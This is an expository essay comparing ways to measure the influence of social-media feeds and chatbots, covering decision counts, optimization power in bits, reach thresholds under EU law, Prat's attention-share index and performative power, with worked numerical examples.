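In person-hours, a minute of a two-hour film counts as much as a minute of scrolling past ten posts, although the software made one choice for the whole film and at least ten for the posts. Someone interested in influence might therefore count choices instead. In 2023, Twitter, now X, reported that the software behind its main feed ran about 5 billion times a day. To compare that figure with others, though, we have to decide what one choice is, and that decision can change the count by a factor of millions.

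### From a request to a feed

Large platforms still use a two-stage design that Google engineers described a decade ago in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016). One model selects a manageable number of candidates from all the videos, and another ranks them, because scoring every item for every user would take far too long. Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?* gives the example of a platform with a billion users and a trillion pieces of content, which would have 10²¹ possible user-item pairs.

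X (2026) described its current system alongside a code release in May 2026. When a user opens the For You feed, the software loads her recent likes, replies and other activity, along with the list of accounts she follows. It then collects candidate posts from a store of recent posts by those accounts and from a search of everyone else's posts. A model converts her history and each post into separate lists of numbers, and the search returns the posts whose numbers best match hers.

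Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen, and anything from accounts she has blocked or muted. For each remaining post, a larger model estimates the probability of 15 responses. Eleven are welcome or neutral, such as liking, replying, watching the video and lingering on the post. The other four are marking it as uninteresting, muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The software combines the 15 estimates into one number:

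**score = sum of (weight × probability) over all the responses**

X's description doesn't give the weights, so suppose that a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a block −50. Post A has a 5% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block, so it scores 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.100. Post B has chances of 8%, 0.2% and 0.01%, and scores 0.08 + 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.095, so post A ranks first. If a reply counted 9 instead of 10, post B would rank first, by 0.093 to 0.090.

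The software then lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts she doesn't follow, sorts the list and keeps the top posts. A final filter removes deleted posts, spam and violent material. The finished feed also includes ads.

The number of candidates varies with the company, the year and the part of the app. del Río (2016), in university lecture slides on the YouTube paper, described a cut from millions of videos to hundreds. Twitter said that in 2023 it drew about 1,500 posts per request from a pool of hundreds of millions, with ten predicted responses for each post. X gives no number for 2026, but the blogger codepointer, who went through the code released that January, put it in the thousands in *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*. The number is far higher for ads. *SplitNet architecture for ad candidate ranking* (2019) reported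 that Twitter evaluated hundreds of thousands of candidates for each ad request.

### Ten minutes, counted several ways

Suppose someone spends ten minutes on Twitter's 2023 feed and the app sends four requests. Twitter served more than 150 billion posts a day in about 5 billion runs, or roughly 30 per run, so four requests would bring about 120 posts. To choose them, the software would score 6,000 candidates and make 60,000 predictions. If each request also triggered one ad request with 200,000 candidates, the total would rise from 6,000 candidates to 806,000, while the screen would show perhaps four more items.

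(Twitter's 150 billion are posts sent to devices, and many of them probably never appeared in front of anyone. If 500 million people had used Twitter every day, which is a generous assumption, each would have received 300.)

A chatbot builds its reply out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and the model repeats the calculation with that token added to the text. A 200-word reply takes about 270 tokens. At the 1.7 minutes per message estimated earlier from panel data, a person gets through about six messages in ten minutes. If each reply has ten sentences and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, which is an ordinary size, the two sessions compare like this:

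| What counts as one decision | Ten minutes on Twitter's 2023 feed | Ten minutes with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A request or message | 4 | 6 |
| A displayed post or sentence | 120 | 60 |
| A chosen token | none | 1,620 |
| A scored candidate | 6,000 posts | 162 million tokens |

In the ten minutes each person spent, the chatbot handled slightly more requests than the recommender system, displayed fewer items, and scored 27,000 times as many candidates.

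Which system has the larger daily total also depends on the unit, so a writer could make either look dominant without an arithmetical error. Twitter's recommender ran 5 billion times a day in 2023, nearly twice the 2.6 billion messages a day that ChatGPT's consumer users sent in June 2025. But those runs scored about 7.5 trillion posts, while ChatGPT's replies, under the assumptions above, involved about 71 quadrillion token scores, more than 9,000 times as many.

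These counts are useful for planning capacity. Twitter reported that one run took 220 seconds of processor time, spread over enough machines to finish in under 1.5 seconds. At 5 billion runs a day, that would keep nearly 13 million processor cores busy around the clock. The counts are also useful for tracking one system over time, as long as the company keeps counting the same unit.

A higher count of ranking decisions needn't mean more influence. If Twitter had doubled its candidates to 3,000, the extra 1,500 would have been posts that the retrieval stage rated as less promising. Most would have ranked too low for anyone to see, so the feed would hardly have changed. Model size is no better a guide to influence. Brookings put Facebook's feed model at 12 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. That is about 70 times the 175 billion in GPT-3, a language model that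 OpenAI released in 2020, but it doesn't follow that the feed was 70 times as influential.

A tally of tokens also gives every choice the same weight, even though the choices differ greatly in importance. In a chatbot's reply about a rash, most tokens follow almost automatically from the ones before, but whether the reply advises seeing a doctor "today" or "eventually" could matter more than every other word in it.

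### Optimization power in bits

A count also treats picking one post out of two as equal to picking one out of 1,500. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, proposed a measure that distinguishes them. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, started from an ordering of outcomes from worst to best and asked how small a target the process had hit:

**optimization power = −log₂(fraction of possible outcomes ranked at least as high as the one achieved)**

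Optimization power is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. In a simple example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), someone gets the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the optimization power is 2 bits.

For a feed that puts the highest-scoring of 1,500 equally likely posts at the top:

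−log₂(1 ÷ 1,500) ≈ 10.6 bits

The tenth-best post would score 7.2 bits. So the measure reflects how selective a choice is, but it grows slowly. Doubling the number of candidates to 3,000 adds only one bit.

The number of bits depends on how the outcome is defined, even when the software does the same thing. The 10.6 bits measure the choice of the top post on one screen from the 1,500 posts that survive retrieval. Choosing the best set of 30 posts for the feed, in any order, counts as about 208 bits, or about 316 if their order matters. If the pool is 300 million posts instead of 1,500, choosing the top post alone counts as 28 bits.

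Many of those 28 bits come from leaving out posts that no sensible system would show, such as posts in languages the user can't read. Similarly, one exact chatbot reply of 270 tokens counts for nearly 4,500 bits against a baseline of random tokens, but almost all of those bits come from being in English and making sense. Very few might be left if the baseline were what another chatbot would have written.

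*Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the count of outcomes with a default distribution, meaning the probability of each outcome if nobody had optimized anything. The number of bits then depends on the default. If a chronological feed would have put an equally good or better post at the top one time in four, the ranker scores 2 bits against that feed rather than 10.6. If the chronological feed would certainly have done so, the ranker scores zero. A commenter on the post argued that working out the default distribution is "the entire problem, basically". This seems right for feeds, since it requires knowing what people would have seen otherwise.

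The ordering must also be fixed in advance because, as *Defining optimization* points out, one could describe any result afterward as exactly what a system was optimizing for. The obvious ordering for a feed is the platform's own score, by which the top post is always the best of 1,500. The user's ordering may be different. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a Stanford-led study found that X's algorithm wrongly counts outrage as interest. If the user would have ranked the top post 750th out of 1,500, the same choice counts as 10.6 bits by X's ordering and 1 bit by the user's.

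Prediction errors have a similar effect, because X's model makes noisy estimates of what the user will do. If the post it ranks first is really only the hundredth most likely to get the responses X wants, the choice amounts to 3.9 bits of optimization.

### Why the bits don't add up to influence

Multiplying 10.6 bits by Twitter's 5 billion daily runs gives 53 billion bits. If the runs are independent, this total measures how unlikely it is that random selection would have put the top-scoring post first on all 5 billion screens. An election between two equally likely candidates involves only one bit, but the 53 billion bits could still leave its result unchanged, because bits about screens can't be converted into bits about votes.

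A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* raised a related objection with an extreme case. An AI that wants only to stop a coin from landing heads can score about one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a structure around the Sun to power its search for any surviving trace. The score depends only on how improbable the result was, not on what else the AI did to the world. A platform that changed a close election would also score about one bit, less than it scores each time it picks a video to recommend.

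Another reader imagined a machine that solves a puzzle with eight possible states. It scores 3 bits for solving the puzzle once and 6 for solving it twice, although it hasn't become any better at puzzles. Adding bits across users has the same flaw. If a platform doubles its traffic without changing its ranker, the total doubles, so the total largely measures use. A commenter on *SEQ RERUN Measuring Optimization Power* suggested measuring bits per second instead, but noted that this would reward clock speed, and that running a desk calculator a billion times faster doesn't make it intelligent.

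A worse problem with the sum is that random choices also add to it. The formula never gives a negative number, and it gives zero only for the worst possible outcome. A feed that picked its top post at random from 1,500 candidates would average about 1.4 bits per request, because it would sometimes pick a good post by luck. Over 5 billion requests, that would add up to about 7 billion bits.

*Optimisation Measures* (2023) looked for a better formula, one that uses numerical values for outcomes instead of only their order. The post lists six requirements. A measure should vary smoothly. Multiplying all the values by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, shouldn't change it. It should be zero if an action leaves the expected value unchanged, and it should rise whenever the expected value rises. For a random mixture of two actions, it should equal the weighted average of their separate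 scores. The post includes a proof that the only measures satisfying all six amount to the expected value itself on some chosen scale, so they simply show how much better things turned out.

Yudkowsky's formula fails three of the six, and an example adapted from the proof shows how. Suppose a viewer would value three videos at 0, 3 and 4, and each is equally likely by default. A recommender that always shows the middle video provides a value of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. One that shows the best or the worst video with equal probability provides an average value of 2 but scores 0.79 bits, so the formula assigns more optimization power to the recommender that serves the viewer worse.

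*Optimisation Measures* also describes an alternative from the researcher Scott Garrabrant, which measures the smallest departure from the default that would have done at least as well. It does not meet the requirement about mixtures, so it can't be broken into a score for each outcome, and there are no bits per recommendation to add up. The post leaves open how any measure should combine over a sequence of events, which a total across users would need.

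Bits also don't measure whether a choice was worth making. Suppose the 50 highest-scoring of the 1,500 candidates are all clips of the same goal from last night's match. Getting any one of them to the top takes 4.9 bits, and picking the best-scoring clip among them takes another 5.6. More than half of the feed's optimization power has gone into choosing which clip of the goal the user sees, though she would have behaved the same with any of them.

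Yudkowsky conceded that we can't calculate exact optimization power for most real problems. He offered the calculation as an ideal for thinking about less tidy cases, like the ideal of updating probabilities over every possible hypothesis, which nobody really does. This is useful because applying the ideal requires us to state the ordering, the alternatives and the baseline, which are usually all missing from claims about the power of "the algorithm".

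### Many small choices with one objective

The number of choices still matters because a platform uses the same formula to rank items for everyone. Small effects in the same direction can add up, whereas random ones would cancel out.

Suppose, for illustration, that each post a person reads moves her opinion one small step to the left or right. If both directions are equally likely, she will typically be about 10 steps from where she started after 100 posts and about 100 steps after 10,000, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. If 51% of the steps go right instead, the bias moves her only 2 steps to the right after 100 posts, which is too little to distinguish from random movement. After 10,000 posts it moves her 200 steps, twice the typical random distance, and after a million it moves her 20,000, twenty times that distance. A bias too small to detect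 in any one choice can therefore outweigh the randomness over enough choices.

The illustration assumes that every step lasts. If most of a day's steps wear off overnight, the total never grows much beyond a day's worth, however many years she keeps scrolling. The illustration also assumes that the steps go in a consistent direction. X's formula consistently favours likes, replies and time on the post. Whether that pushes opinions one way depends on which posts get those responses, which could differ between users.

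Feedback makes accumulation more plausible. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that the algorithm receives a signal about every post it shows, because the user either engages with it or doesn't. Platforms can therefore correct millions of small errors in predicting engagement. The Institute's essay argues that platforms rank by engagement because they have no good way to connect one choice about what to show someone with its long-term effect.

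Before YouTube began ranking videos by watch time in 2012, it ranked them by how likely people were to click on them, and misleading and sexualized thumbnails became ubiquitous. No single ranking decision mattered much, but together they rewarded these thumbnails often enough to change what people uploaded. A study of what one viewer does after one recommendation would not measure this effect on the supply of videos.

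Resharing can also magnify small changes. In a simulation in the Knight essay, a platform makes users slightly less likely to see a particular post. A 10% reduction barely changes the post's reach, but a 20% reduction cuts it tenfold, because the post stops spreading beyond its author's immediate network. The essay warns against relying on the specific numbers, but they show why simple multiplication cannot convert the size of an intervention into the size of its effect.

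Where multiplication does work, the total effect is the count times the effect per choice. If a change in ranking raised the chance of a click by a tenth of a percentage point, it would produce 150 million more clicks a day over 150 billion displayed posts. We couldn't calculate those extra clicks from the count alone. Measuring the effect per choice takes an experiment, such as the one Nature Asia (2026) reported, in which researchers switched X users between algorithmic and chronological feeds. Performative power, which measures how much a platform can change users' behaviour, is also based on the effect rather than the count.

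### Selecting an output and steering the world

Yudkowsky's formula applies to a finished result, but optimization can also be defined by how a system behaves on the way there. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting points, and keeps doing so when disturbed.

One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps correct for the change and reach the same answer. Another example is a team building a house, who will rebuild a wall in the morning if an intruder pulls it down at night. Billiard balls fail the test, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A network that identifies faces in photographs also fails, because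 it takes an image, gives an answer and stops.

A single feed request resembles the face recognizer. The software receives candidate posts, scores them and returns a list. If we delete the top-scoring post before the sorting step, the next one moves up, and no later step restores the deleted post. If the user puts her phone down, the request has no further effect on her. It may have selected one post out of 300 million, which is 28 bits of selection, but it cannot overcome obstacles to bring about a result.

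Unlike the ranker alone, the loop of users, creators, the ranking model and its regular retraining plausibly forms something close to an optimizing system in Flint's sense, with high engagement as the target. Twitter continuously retrained its 2023 ranking model on people's interactions. If users got bored with cooking videos and started scrolling past them, the model's predicted engagement for those videos would fall, other videos would take their place, and engagement would recover. This example does not show how strongly the loop resists disturbance.

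The loop is also easy to redirect, which Flint calls retargetability. Engineers can change a robot's goal by altering a few places in its memory, but nobody can change where a ball rolls without reshaping the valley. YouTube's engineers similarly redirected an existing system in 2012 when they changed its target from clicks to watch time.

Flint's test also helps separate what the loop steers from what it only affects. If a news event shifted users' political views, the loop would adapt to their new tastes and engagement would return to its old level, but nothing in X's formula would return their views to what they had been. Political views could still move a long way as a side effect of targeting engagement, and we have to measure them to find out whether they do.

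The definition doesn't assign shares of responsibility. Flint gives the example of a person who is trying to make money and would fail without a liver, though it makes little sense to say the liver is optimizing for money. Likewise, removing either the ranker or the people who post would change what happens on X. People argue over whether Twitter's algorithm or its users are to blame for negativity, and the Knight essay considers it a product of both. To measure the ranker's part, we would need to compare outcomes with and without it.

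For chatbots, the target usually comes from the user. Someone who asks for a cover letter, says the draft is too formal and asks for another is steering the result towards what she wants, much as the builders do with the wall. She and the chatbot form the optimizing system together, and she can redirect it with a sentence. The company also retrains the model, on a much slower cycle, towards targets of its own, such as answers that people rate highly.

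Software agents fit Flint's definition with less help from the user. In one of his examples, a robot has the goal of getting a ball to the bottom of a valley. The ball would roll down an open slope without help, but the robot can also lift it over a barrier, so the system with the robot withstands more kinds of interference. An agent that finds a website down and gets the information elsewhere is robust in the same way. It could work around dozens of such obstacles in an afternoon, and all of that work would count as one request.

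## Reach, attention share and performative power

Regulators have to choose which services to inspect before anyone has measured how those services affect people. The European Union chooses mainly by reach, because companies can count users from their own records. Researchers have proposed two measures that come closer to measuring influence: the share of people's attention a source holds, and the change in behaviour a platform could cause.

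### Reach as a legal threshold

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, imposes extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Legislators reasoned in the preamble that risks from services of this size "may have a disproportionate impact" (Council of the EU, 2022).

Anyone who sees or hears something on the service at least once in the month counts as a user, even without registering or clicking on anything. The company should count only once a person who uses both the app and the website.

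OpenAI publishes this count for ChatGPT search, the part of ChatGPT that searches the web. The two earliest figures below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

| Period ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
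| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The latest figure is more than four times the threshold. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to elections, minors, public security and users' wellbeing. ChatGPT is the first chatbot to receive the designation (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*).

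The search engine label fits only part of ChatGPT. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it answers queries, including by searching the web, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). But a conversation with ChatGPT needn't involve a web search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the search users are only some of ChatGPT's users in the EU. The 185.6 million is therefore a minimum for ChatGPT's reach there, and OpenAI itself warns against using the figure for anything except compliance. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function too, as a system "related" to search, but the Commission hasn't settled this.

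Reach matters less in the EU's AI Act, which regulates the models behind such services. Under Article 51, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, after weighing the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach.

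Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU's internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The annex also lists the number of registered end users as a criterion, but sets no figure. A bank that runs its whole call centre on a model and a florist who tried it once can each count as one business user. The European Commission's *Recital 111* provides for an overall assessment of all the criteria, so this crude count doesn't have to be decisive.

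### Deciding whom to examine

A threshold of this kind determines which services get examined, much as a minimum age determines who is offered a medical screening test. Designation under the DSA isn't a finding of wrongdoing, and the Commission can withdraw it if a service stays below 45 million users for a year.

Roblox, a games platform that the Commission designated on the same day as ChatGPT, estimated that it averaged 46.6 million monthly users. With 4% fewer, it would have missed the threshold, though its effect on each remaining user would presumably have been the same. ChatGPT search was just under the threshold in March 2025 and far over it six months later. That jump is strong evidence of adoption, but the average new user may have asked it very little.

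Officials sometimes claim more than user counts can support. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, said the designations were in line with the three services' "large impact on our citizens and society". The companies had declared large numbers of users, but the risk assessments are supposed to determine whether the impact is large.

The first review of the threshold, the European Commission's *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), concluded that 45 million was "well calibrated" to capture services that may cause systemic harm. Its main evidence was that the rule had worked quickly and covered many kinds of service. By then the Commission had made 25 designations, including the shopping sites Temu and Shein within about a year of their starting to host other sellers in the EU. This is good evidence that the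 rule is easy to apply, but the Commission didn't compare designated services with those just below the threshold, so it isn't evidence about harm.

A count of users can at least lead to research on influence, because the DSA requires more relevant information once a service is over the threshold. Companies have to consider how severe and how probable a harm is, and may consider how many people it could affect and whether it is reversible. Independent researchers who pass a vetting process can request internal data to study these risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine give the example of AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group that is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take clicks away from news sites.

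### Attention share

Reach counts everyone in a source's audience equally, regardless of what other sources they use. But if a television channel starts lying, a voter who watches it and also reads three newspapers has a better chance of noticing than a voter who gets all her news from that channel.

The economist Andrea Prat built a measure on this difference in *Media Power* (2018). Prat defined a media company's power as its ability to make voters choose differently from how they would choose if its reporting were unbiased. The measure starts from attention share. For each voter, we take the fraction of her news that comes from the company, counting zero if she never uses it, and then we average over all voters. In the simplest version of the model:

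**power index = a ÷ (1 − a)**

where *a* is the company's attention share. The index has a maximum of 1, which a company reaches when it has half of all attention.

The formula comes from a model election with two candidates, in which each voter remembers one news item and votes according to it. If all reporting were unbiased, a fraction *v* of the items would favour the better candidate, so she would get a fraction *v* of the votes. If a company with attention share *a* reports only items that favour her opponent, her share falls to (1 − *a*) × *v*, and she loses if that is below one half. The largest *v* at which the company can bring her down to a tie is 1 ÷ (2 × (1 − *a*)). With that *v*, her lead under unbiased reporting would have been 2*v* − 1, which equals *a* ÷ (1 − *a*). The index is therefore the largest winning margin that the company could overturn.

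In a hypothetical electorate of 1,000 people, a television station has 400 viewers, who follow no other news. A newspaper has 400 different readers, who each divide their attention equally between it and three other sources. Each outlet reaches 40% of the electorate.

- station: a = 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, and the index is 0.40 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.67
- newspaper: a = 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, and the index is 0.10 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.11

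The station could overturn a lead of 67 percentage points, and the newspaper could overturn one of 11, although their reach is identical.

These margins are alarming because Prat deliberately assumed the worst. In the calculation, voters don't suspect bias or switch sources when the coverage changes, and the owner is willing to sacrifice all accuracy to elect one candidate. Real voters discount what they hear from a source they distrust, and a station that praised a hopeless candidate every night would lose viewers. The index is therefore an upper bound, as Prat intended. A regulator deciding whether to approve a merger doesn't know how gullible voters will be in ten years, so it makes some sense to ask what the merged company could do at worst.

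Measured effects are much smaller. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared American towns where cable companies had introduced Fox News by 2000 with towns where they hadn't, and estimated that the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. The channel was new and had a limited audience, so this result doesn't contradict the bound, but it does show why the index shouldn't be read as a forecast.

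### Many authors or one voice

Prat's index best fits a company with an editorial line. A feed's posts come from thousands of people who disagree, so it has no single line. Someone who gets 30% of her news from Facebook may be hearing from a left-wing cousin, a right-wing neighbour and the local paper, and it would be odd to treat them as one source.

In the worst case, though, the company that runs the feed could act like a single editor. It could hide the neighbour's posts even though it can't write them, and a large platform will always have enough genuine posts in favour of either candidate to fill a feed. An upper bound on the platform's influence should therefore count all of the feed's news attention as the platform's. That number is far too high as an estimate of the feed's influence in normal use, because much of the content pushes people in opposite directions.

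Prat's measure combines the outlets that one company controls, so Facebook and Instagram would count as one source under Meta. That seems right, because the same managers could change the ranking on both.

A chatbot fits the index better in one respect, because it writes every sentence of its answer, so a slant in the model could affect every reply on a subject. Readers also can't see other people's answers, which would make the slant harder to notice than one on a front page. Several products may use the same underlying model, so someone who checks one assistant's answer against another's could be asking the same model twice. Anyone computing the index would then need to count the two apps as one source.

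Chatbots have a small share of news attention, and far fewer people get news from them than from Facebook. Prat's measure counts only attention to news, so two hours of cooking videos on YouTube or a ten-minute conversation with ChatGPT about a letter to the landlord would add nothing to either platform's measured power over an election. If a voter follows no other news and spends perhaps five minutes asking a chatbot about the candidates the day before the election, the chatbot has 100% of that voter's news attention.

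The user also chooses the question, and she can object to the answer or ask for the other side's case, which the voters in Prat's model can't do. Neither that model nor any count of minutes can show whether people actually do so.

### Performative power

Attention share measures exposure, which the index turns into power only through assumptions about voters. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) proposed measuring the change in people's behaviour directly. They wanted a tool for competition law, where officials usually have to define a market before they can say whether a company dominates it. Markets are difficult to define for digital platforms, which serve several groups at once and often charge users nothing.

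Their measure is the largest average change that a company could cause by altering its algorithm:

**P = sup over f in F of (1 ÷ |U|) × Σ over u in U of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]**

*U* is the set of participants, such as a platform's viewers, |*U*| is their number, and *u* is one of them. *F* is the set of actions open to the company, and *f* is one action, such as a new ranking formula. *z(u)* is the current data on participant *u*, such as how many minutes of political video she watches in a day, and *z_f(u)* is what that data would be if the company took action *f*. "Dist" is a distance between the two, which for minutes is the size of the difference. *E* is the expected value, used because people's behaviour is partly random. The sum divided by |*U*| is the average distance per participant. "Sup", short for supremum, is the largest average that any action produces, or the limit that the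 averages approach if no single action attains it.

Suppose a platform with four viewers considers three changes. The first promotes political videos, the second removes them from the home page, and the third shows more of them to the people who watch least and fewer to the people who watch most. The table lists each viewer's daily minutes of political video.

| Viewer | Now | Promote | Remove from home page | Even out |
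|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 14 | 4 | 20 |
| Ben | 20 | 22 | 12 | 10 |
| Chloe | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Dev | 30 | 34 | 20 | 20 |
| Average distance from now | – | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Change in the average | – | +3 | −6 | 0 |

The action that evens out the viewing gives a performative power of 10 minutes per viewer per day. Total viewing doesn't change under that action, so an analyst who looked only at the average would conclude that the platform had done nothing. Performative power includes the effect because increases and decreases in viewing both count as change.

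Nobody can observe Ana under two algorithms on the same day, so an experiment assigns different people to different versions and compares the averages. The difference in averages can't be larger than the average distance, so any such result is a lower bound on performative power, provided the company could have taken the action tested. Investigators don't need to know what the company was trying to achieve, or whether it succeeded.

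The investigator makes several choices when using the measure, including who the participants are and what *z* describes. The participants could be video makers instead of viewers, with *z* describing the length and subject of their videos. In a study of AI search summaries, they could be news publishers, with *z* counting their monthly visits from search. This flexibility is useful, but it means a platform has no single performative power. Ten minutes of viewing and ten visits to a newspaper are not on the same scale, so anyone comparing two systems has to use the same outcome for both.

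The set of actions, *F*, needs even more care. Any company can cause a huge change by switching its service off. If *F* includes that action and we measure time spent on the service, performative power is at least the average number of hours per user, because users lose all their time on the service. The measure adds information to a count of hours only if *F* is limited to realistic alternatives, such as changes in ranking that would keep the service running.

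#### Learning and steering

Hardt and colleagues use performative power to separate two ways a platform can improve its predictions. It can learn what people already like, or it can steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict and sell. For example, a video service might notice that a viewer enjoys cooking videos, or it might reward creators for making every episode alike so that audiences behave more predictably.

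"Performative Power" proves that a company with low performative power gains little from steering people, given some conditions on how it measures its errors. Because it can hardly move people, it does almost as well by fitting its model to past data. The paper compares such a company to a small seller in a competitive market, who has to accept the going price.

In a theoretical model of performative power, a monopoly has the most power if it can tailor its decisions to individuals. Competition reduces that power, and two companies offering perfect substitutes can end up with none. Participants in the model change their behaviour to get a better result from the algorithm, as when a video maker changes a title to rank higher. They will accept only a limited amount of trouble if an equally good service is available elsewhere.

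When TikTok went offline, many Americans opened Instagram, which suggests that the apps are imperfect substitutes. Each company might therefore have less power over its users than the hours they spend on its app suggest. But performative power is defined for one company acting alone. If every feed ranks by engagement, the shared practice could have a large effect on everyone even if each company had little power to change people's behaviour by itself.

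### An experiment on search results

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) applied the definition in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, a study of how far a search engine can redirect clicks by rearranging its results. They didn't have access to Google's systems, so they wrote a browser extension that imitated a ranking change on the user's computer.

More than 80 participants installed the extension and searched as usual. For each search, the extension randomly altered the results page or left it unchanged before the user saw it. One alteration, for instance, swapped the first and second results. The researchers recorded which position the user clicked and collected tens of thousands of clicks over several months.

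In the experiment, moving the top Google result down one place reduced its clicks by about 42% on average. The result was moved down on some searches and not on others, at random, which isolates the effect of position. Ordinary click records can't isolate it because the first result is usually also the best one, so people might click on it most because of its position or because it answers their question.

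To turn this percentage into performative power, we also need to know how often people normally click the top result. If they clicked it in 40% of searches (an invented figure), a 42% fall would bring that to about 23%. Google could then change about 17 clicks in every 100 searches by swapping two results. This is a lower bound on its performative power, because a larger change to the page might have a larger effect.

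The researchers related their findings to the Google Shopping case, in which the Commission fined Google in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service. The Commission had cited evidence that moving a result from first place to third cut its clicks by about half. The new experiment, conducted outside Google, is consistent with that evidence.

The study's 80 participants are a small sample, even if they produced many clicks, and people who agree to install a research extension may not search like everyone else. Each alteration affected a single search, so users had no time to learn that the top result had become less reliable. If Google put worse results first every day, some people would start to scroll further or change search engine, so the long-term effect could be smaller. The researchers measured clicks, and a click on a shop's page is several steps from a purchase, let alone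 a changed opinion.

The result doesn't transfer easily to feeds or chatbots. In a video feed that plays one clip at a time, the user has no list to choose from and can only watch or swipe. A chatbot may give one recommendation with no second result to compare it with. That could increase the effect of position or make people more careful, and we can't tell which from an experiment on search pages.

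### One pair, several rankings

An invented country with a million adults, one feed and one assistant shows how much the measures can differ. The feed has 400,000 users, who each spend an hour a day on it. The assistant has 450,000 monthly users, who average four minutes a day.

Every adult follows election news for 20 minutes a day. The 40% who use the feed get six of those minutes from it, and the 45% who use the assistant get half a minute from it. The feed's attention share is therefore 0.4 × 6 ÷ 20, or 12%, and the assistant's is 0.45 × 0.5 ÷ 20, or about 1.1%.

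Each company could also promote one of two similar savings accounts for a month. Suppose the promotion would change the choice of 1% of the feed's users, who mostly scroll past it, and 5% of the assistant's users, many of whom ask which account to open. The distance here is 1 if a person's choice changes and 0 if it doesn't. Finally, each company could change how much football video people watch, by an average of ten minutes a day for the feed's users and 12 seconds for the assistant's.

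| Measure | Feed | Assistant | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly reach | 400,000 | 450,000 | Assistant |
| Person-hours a day | 400,000 | 30,000 | Feed |
| Share of attention to election news | 12% | 1.1% | Feed |
| Prat's index | 13.6 points | 1.1 points | Feed |
| Performative power over savings accounts | 0.4% of adults | 2.25% of adults | Assistant |
| Performative power over football viewing | 4 minutes per adult | 5 seconds per adult | Feed |

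Both services reach more than a tenth of adults, so regulators would examine both under a rule like the EU's. The feed takes up 13 times as many hours as the assistant, but the assistant could change 22,500 people's savings accounts and the feed only 4,000.

The assistant's lead on savings depends on the invented 5%. If the feed's effect stayed at 1%, the assistant would stay ahead as long as it changed the choices of more than 0.9% of its users. We can't tell from hours of use whether it does. Each system's optimization power, in bits, wouldn't help either, because it measures how selective the system is, not how people respond.

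The football row shows that performative power doesn't inherently favour assistants. A feed has great power over what people watch because it supplies the videos. Claims that one technology is "more influential" than another usually omit the outcome being influenced, and the ranking can reverse depending on which outcome is chosen.

### Power and its use

Both Prat's index and performative power describe what a company could do. If the assistant in the invented country presented the two savings accounts evenly to everyone who asked, the company would not be using its performative power. That power would still be 2.25% of adults, because the company could start promoting one of the accounts tomorrow.

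Regulators need to know about both. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, explains that performative power can be used to judge in advance whether a platform could plausibly cause a change, or to measure the effect of something it has already done. For the second use, *F* contains only the conduct in question. In a case like Google Shopping, an investigator would ask how many clicks rival services lost because of the ranking Google actually used, which may be far fewer than Google could have taken from them.

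A company can also use its power without meaning to. The definition doesn't refer to intentions, so it covers a feed that ranks by predicted engagement and unintentionally keeps people up late. It doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones either. An assistant that moved 5% of its users to a cheaper savings account would score the same as one that moved 5% to a more expensive account.

The baseline can hide power that a company is already using. *z(u)* describes behaviour under the current algorithm, so if a feed already pushes football as hard as it can, an investigator who considers only further increases will find almost no effect on football viewing. To see the effect, she has to include an action that removes the push, such as switching some users to a chronological feed.

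## Experiments on what feeds change

Comparing heavy users of a feed with light users won't show what the feed does to people. A man who reads political posts for three hours a day may be angry because of the posts, or he may read them because he was angry to begin with. The ranking makes the problem worse by showing him more of what he responds to, so angry people would see angry posts even if the posts changed no one's mind.

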